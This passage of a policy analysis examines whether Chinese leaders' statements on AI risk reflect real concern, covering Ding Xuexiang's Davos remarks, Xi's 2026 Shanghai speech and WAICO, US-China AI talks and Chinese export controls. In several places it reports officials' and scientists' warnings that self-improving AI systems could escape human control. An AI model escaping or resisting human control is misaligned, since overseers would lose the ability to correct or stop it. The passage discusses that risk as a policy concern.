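That summer China also proposed an international organisation for AI. A year later, in July 2026, governments signed an agreement in Shanghai establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), lists Ding among the officials present at the conference's opening events. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand spoke.

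Xi called WAICO an answer to the "call of the Global South" and announced offers to go with it. Over five years, China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars. It will also build centres for applying AI with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. These are practical forms of the sharing that Ding had described at Davos, and they do not restrain anyone's development of AI, including China's.

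WAICO also complicates the call for UN leadership. In 2023 China wanted countries to discuss a new AI institution within the UN framework, but it has since founded one through a separate agreement and based it in Shanghai, where China will find it easier to shape the agenda. Xi still asked countries to recognise the UN's "important role", which is weaker than the "central role" in the official summary of Ding's reply. The change of adjective would mean little by itself, but it came in a prepared speech that also celebrated WAICO, whose aims overlap with the UN's.

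### What Xi added in 2026

Xi's speech on 17 July 2026 was his first in person at the Shanghai conference. He made four recommendations in the bilingual text, Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. In the second, on risk, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Little of this was new, since the Politburo had called for monitoring, warning and emergency systems after a study session on AI in April 2025, and human control had been in the Initiative since 2023.

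Xi also distinguished "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). The Chinese terms suggest dangers that arise within the technology and those that follow from its use, though he gave no examples of either. Earlier leaders' statements focused more on misuse, where the danger comes from the person using the system.

The clearest addition came near the end, when Xi spoke of measures to prevent loss of control (失控). Human control had long been an official goal, but now the top leader was publicly warning against losing it. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI. In January 2026 he had raised it at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general.

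Chinese specialists had raised the risk of losing control of AI well before Xi did. Concordia AI reports that a draft plan from the national cybersecurity standards committee proposed standards on loss of control in January 2025, the month of Ding's Davos reply. In July 2025 Zheng Nanning, the scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the Shanghai conference that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Xi added the top leader's authority to the concern. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that the country's AI regulator also flagged the risk in September 2026.

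The official English version weakens the sentence slightly by stating that AI is "advancing at a staggering speed" and then listing what people must do about it. In Chinese, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control. This is close to Ding's comparison with a car, since both men link speed to safeguards and neither proposes going slower. But Ding had presented good brakes as a reason for confidence, while Xi's sentence implies that current safeguards will not be enough for future systems.

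The two versions also differ on the "development and security" formula. In Chinese, Xi said China always gives the two equal weight (发展和安全并重). In the English version, China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", so a foreign reader may think Xi put safety first.

Xi did not warn of a race. The closest he came was to complain that other governments stretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others. Ding's "disorderly competition," by contrast, could at least in principle have included China among the competitors.

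## Do his remarks show real concern about AI risk?

Outsiders cannot observe what Ding privately believes about AI. Some analysts take his Davos reply as a sign of real worry and an opening for cooperation. Others see it as diplomacy by a country that was behind in AI and short of American chips. Both could be right, since a government can fear a danger and also use it for diplomatic ends. But the two readings imply different things about what China would do next, and nearly two years of policy now offer some evidence.

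### The case for real concern

Concordia AI concludes that Ding's reply signalled "a heightened sense of concern" and that China still hopes to avert an unconstrained AI arms race. It bases this on the novelty of two phrases he used, "gray rhino" and "disorderly competition". It adds that top officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and that earlier uses of the term in finance came with concrete government action.

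Brian Tse, who founded and runs Concordia AI, made the argument to an American audience in an August 2025 TIME article, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* He used Ding's comparison of safety to a car's brakes to dispute the claim that America must race ahead because China does not care about safety. He wrote that safety is "a prerequisite" for Chinese leaders. He added that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market, and that China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years.

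Those figures show that regulators were busy, but they are weaker evidence of what the regulators were worried about, because Chinese AI rules also cover forbidden content. Tse also wanted the two governments to resume talks, so he had reason to present China's record favourably.

MIRI put Ding's remarks first in its April 2026 memo on China's willingness to coordinate and second in the July version, below Xi's warning about loss of control. Both memos cite only encouraging statements. For example, they quote Ding on the rhino and the UN but omit his assurance that China already has the rules and institutions to manage AI.

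Another statement in the July memo is more alarming than Ding's. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that the world must stop AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". He wanted people to be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". This was eighteen months before Davos, and Zhang described the danger that most worries MIRI much more plainly than Ding did. His speech is good evidence that Chinese concern about control was already established, so Ding's reply looks less like a turning point.

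### The case for diplomacy and industrial policy

Eight days before Ding spoke, the outgoing Biden administration announced its broadest controls yet on AI chip exports, sorting most of the world into tiers with different rights to buy the chips. Any Chinese leader at Davos that week therefore had a motive to criticise the way countries were competing. Concordia AI concedes that Ding's comments were consistent with China's criticism of American export controls.

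A country that is behind also has less to lose by calling for orderly competition, because the leader gives up more if everyone slows down. If the UN writes the rules, China can expect support from developing countries, which hold most of the votes in the General Assembly and which Ding had just promised a share in AI.

Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, seems to have found little new in the reply. It writes in the title of its note that Ding "reiterates" China's positions, which it describes as ones China had adopted gradually. This is compatible with Concordia AI's point, which concerns only the two phrases.

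Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* ("What is the biggest risk of AI?") that nobody can yet prove which danger is greatest, so risk assessment becomes "strategic gamesmanship". In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley's companies look indispensable, Europe stresses ethics because it regulates well, and China calls AI safety a global public good. If Dong is right, the danger Ding emphasizes and the remedy he proposes would reflect China's position as much as its fears.

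The fullest recent discussion of China's motives is DigiChina's July 2026 forum, which covers Xi's Shanghai speech and WAICO. None of its contributors mentions Ding. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. She thinks the popularity of China's open-source models gives it a rare chance to make other countries dependent on them. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks Beijing is openly recruiting friends outside the West, and doubts that it would put its promises of equality and diversity ahead of its political preferences.

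Applying this to Ding requires a modest inference. He made the same appeal to poorer countries at Davos, and in October 2026 he was asking foreign executives to support WAICO. But the diplomatic reading would fit almost anything a Chinese leader said abroad, and it does not explain why Ding chose a term that Chinese officials associate with neglected dangers at home, when he could have criticised American policy in the usual phrases.

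Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests in the same forum how concern and self-interest might have grown together. While Chinese models lagged, she writes, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she argues, China needs to address shared international fears if it wants to lead. Ding spoke at the start of that change, the day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it well known abroad.

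### Does new wording lead to action?

The precedent from finance supports Concordia AI only in part. In July 2017 the People's Daily warned of gray rhinos on its front page. Over the following year regulators took over the insurer Anbang and tightened the rules on investment products that banks had kept off their books. But the crackdown had begun months before the newspaper used the phrase, so the warning publicised an existing campaign. Ding's rhino also came from competition between countries, and Beijing cannot give Washington orders the way regulators could give them to Chinese banks.

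Work on AI safety was already under way before Davos. In July 2024, a resolution of the Party's Central Committee linked AI safety with national security. The table compares the main steps of early 2025, as reported by Concordia AI, with what came before.

| Step | Date | What came before Davos |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity standards committee drafts a map of 24 current and future standards, including work on loss of control | January 2025 | The committee's AI safety framework, September 2024 |
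| New National Emergency Response Plan lists AI safety among the risks to monitor | 25 February 2025 | Central Committee resolution, July 2024 |
| Politburo study session calls for "preemptive prevention" of public security risks, including AI | 28 February 2025 | The same resolution |
| NDRC work report mentions building safety and ethics into AI research and applications | March 2025 | No explicit mention in earlier reports |
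| Industry ministry's committee drafts plans for standards on interpretability, agents and risk classification | 27 March 2025 | The committee's creation, December 2024 |

The emergency plan came out five weeks after Ding's reply and replaced one from 2005. Officials are unlikely to have added AI to it because of his answer at Davos. The plan and the reply probably both drew on a policy the leadership had already approved. This is some evidence that Ding meant what he said, but it doesn't show that he was responsible for the measures.

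The NDRC's new phrase is the most likely to be connected with Ding, because he oversees the agency and it had not said this before. But the phrase was a few words in a long economic report, and Concordia AI considers its practical effect uncertain. The Government Work Report issued at the same meetings promoted large models and robots and did not discuss AI safety, although one of its drafters told reporters that AI should develop "under the premise of ensuring safety".

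None of these steps addressed competition between countries, which is what Ding had called a gray rhino. In November 2025, a government white paper on arms control came closer to doing so. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it reaffirmed China's commitment to avoid an AI arms race and called for human control of weapon systems. Reaffirming a commitment is weak evidence of a new policy, and the paper came ten months after Ding's remarks.

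### Which danger did officials fear?

Ding never said what harm he meant by the "rhino". A report published later in 2025 makes it less likely that he meant loss of control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control a "medium-low priority" because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term.

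A gray rhino is by definition likely, so CAICT's assessment put a runaway system closer to a black swan. The report did advise long-term monitoring and technical preparation. CAICT is one think tank and does not speak for Ding, whose portfolio does not include its parent ministry. But its assessment suggests that officials who thought in these terms would have understood his warning to be about a more immediate risk.

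Cyberattacks were one such danger. CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. People without expertise obtained working attack code in about a third of attempts. In an essay, a security think tank also listed slow development among the risks to the nation. It rejected the idea of developing first and governing later, so it did not treat the fear of falling behind as a reason to drop safeguards.

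China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned foreigners against assuming that Chinese statements express the same worries as their own. The organisation, which studies the Party's language, agreed that scientists and officials should seek dialogue on catastrophic risks, but said the search for common ground "must not blind us" to how China views AI and its strategic importance. CAICT's report partly supports this point. It found that foreign safety tests tend to look for frontier risks and malicious intentions in models, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with China's laws, policies and values.

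Official concern shifted in 2026 from what AI systems can say to what they can do, according to Concordia AI's latest annual report, cited in a Jewish World Review column. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026.

Arcesati is still not convinced that China's leaders share the worries of the international AI safety community. She points out in the DigiChina forum that "control" in Chinese AI policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. To her, an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's July speech, seemed to favour a broad meaning that includes preserving human judgment and power. According to a summary in Business Report's *The US and China diverge*, the New York Times likewise reported in August 2026 that China has generally seen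 AI as a manageable technology with more benefits than risks.

These later changes are poor evidence of what Ding meant in January 2025. His own warning at Davos about confrontation between states is better evidence.

### Talks with the United States

Before Ding went to Davos, China had already said it was willing to discuss AI with the United States. The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in May 2024. That August, a Chinese press release indicated that there would be a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The release was about talks between Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, and Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser. The second round never took place under Biden, but in November 2024 he and Xi publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

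Almost sixteen months passed between Ding's reply and the next agreement to talk, which Xi and Trump reached in Beijing in May 2026. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesman says the two leading AI powers need to work together to develop and govern the technology.

The first meeting under that agreement took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng, who leads those talks for China, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report a proposal that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Because the two governments held the dialogue within the trade talks, it fell under He Lifeng rather than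 Ding.

During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. On 11 November Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that Washington had begun work on the new round and that the warning channel was being built. On 24 November Caixin still described the round as due that month.

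Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar who writes on AI and international security, gives more immediate reasons for the return to talks than any in Ding's remarks. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), a translation of her article for Foreign Policy, she cites the speed of AI development and a growing number of accidents involving frontier systems. She also says the heads of leading laboratories in both countries, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, are talking more openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence. She thinks dialogue will not end the rivalry but could keep competition over AI from causing a crisis.

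Beijing still shares Ding's preference for the UN. In September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether talks with Washington would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. The spokesman said China wants the UN to remain "the main channel" and is also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

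The competition has continued alongside the talks. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that left disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. The next day, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

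### Would China accept limits on itself?

China has been most willing to accept limits on how states use AI, provided that they bind the United States equally. The 2024 nuclear statement was one such limit. Bessent says that Xi and Trump also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His account does not mention any way to check that either side complies, and neither promise would slow AI development in China.

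Limits on developers have been softer. In December 2024, a month before Davos, 17 Chinese companies endorsed voluntary safety commitments that CAICT had helped to organise, promising dedicated safety teams, rigorous testing and more openness. CAICT then asked them for details by mid-March 2025. Concordia AI found that the commitments put less emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds than the Seoul summit commitments did. DeepSeek signed the first version but was absent from a slightly expanded one in July 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*.

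A comprehensive AI law would be a stronger test. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but in March 2025 the legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research", and by the end of that year it was not treating the law as urgent. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues that superintelligent systems could threaten human survival and that the State Council should have explicit power to suspend the development or use of especially dangerous AI. That power would be a brake in the sense of Ding's comparison. Zhou admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether a comprehensive law is needed. The lack of one may matter less in China than it would elsewhere, because the Party can halt a company's plans without a law, as it did during the technology crackdown.

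Schaefer expects Xi's 2026 speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and tighter limits on what Chinese developers can publish. In his Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the decisions with the greatest effect will be domestic and guided by self-interest, but that talks can still help by making systems safer and by letting each country see what precautions the other takes.

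The export controls China proposed on 16 October 2026 would directly restrict Chinese companies. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. In July, when such controls were only a rumour, Arcesati could not tell whether they came from worry about unsafe models or fear of losing know-how to foreigners.

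The draft's details do not settle this question. It would control the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. That fits a concern about misuse, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut users off. It fits a wish to protect trade secrets equally well, because customers never receive the model itself. The draft also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of misuse, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

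The controls would limit where Chinese AI can be exported but leave companies free to build more powerful systems at home. They also weaken China's objection to American export controls. Until the government issues a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).
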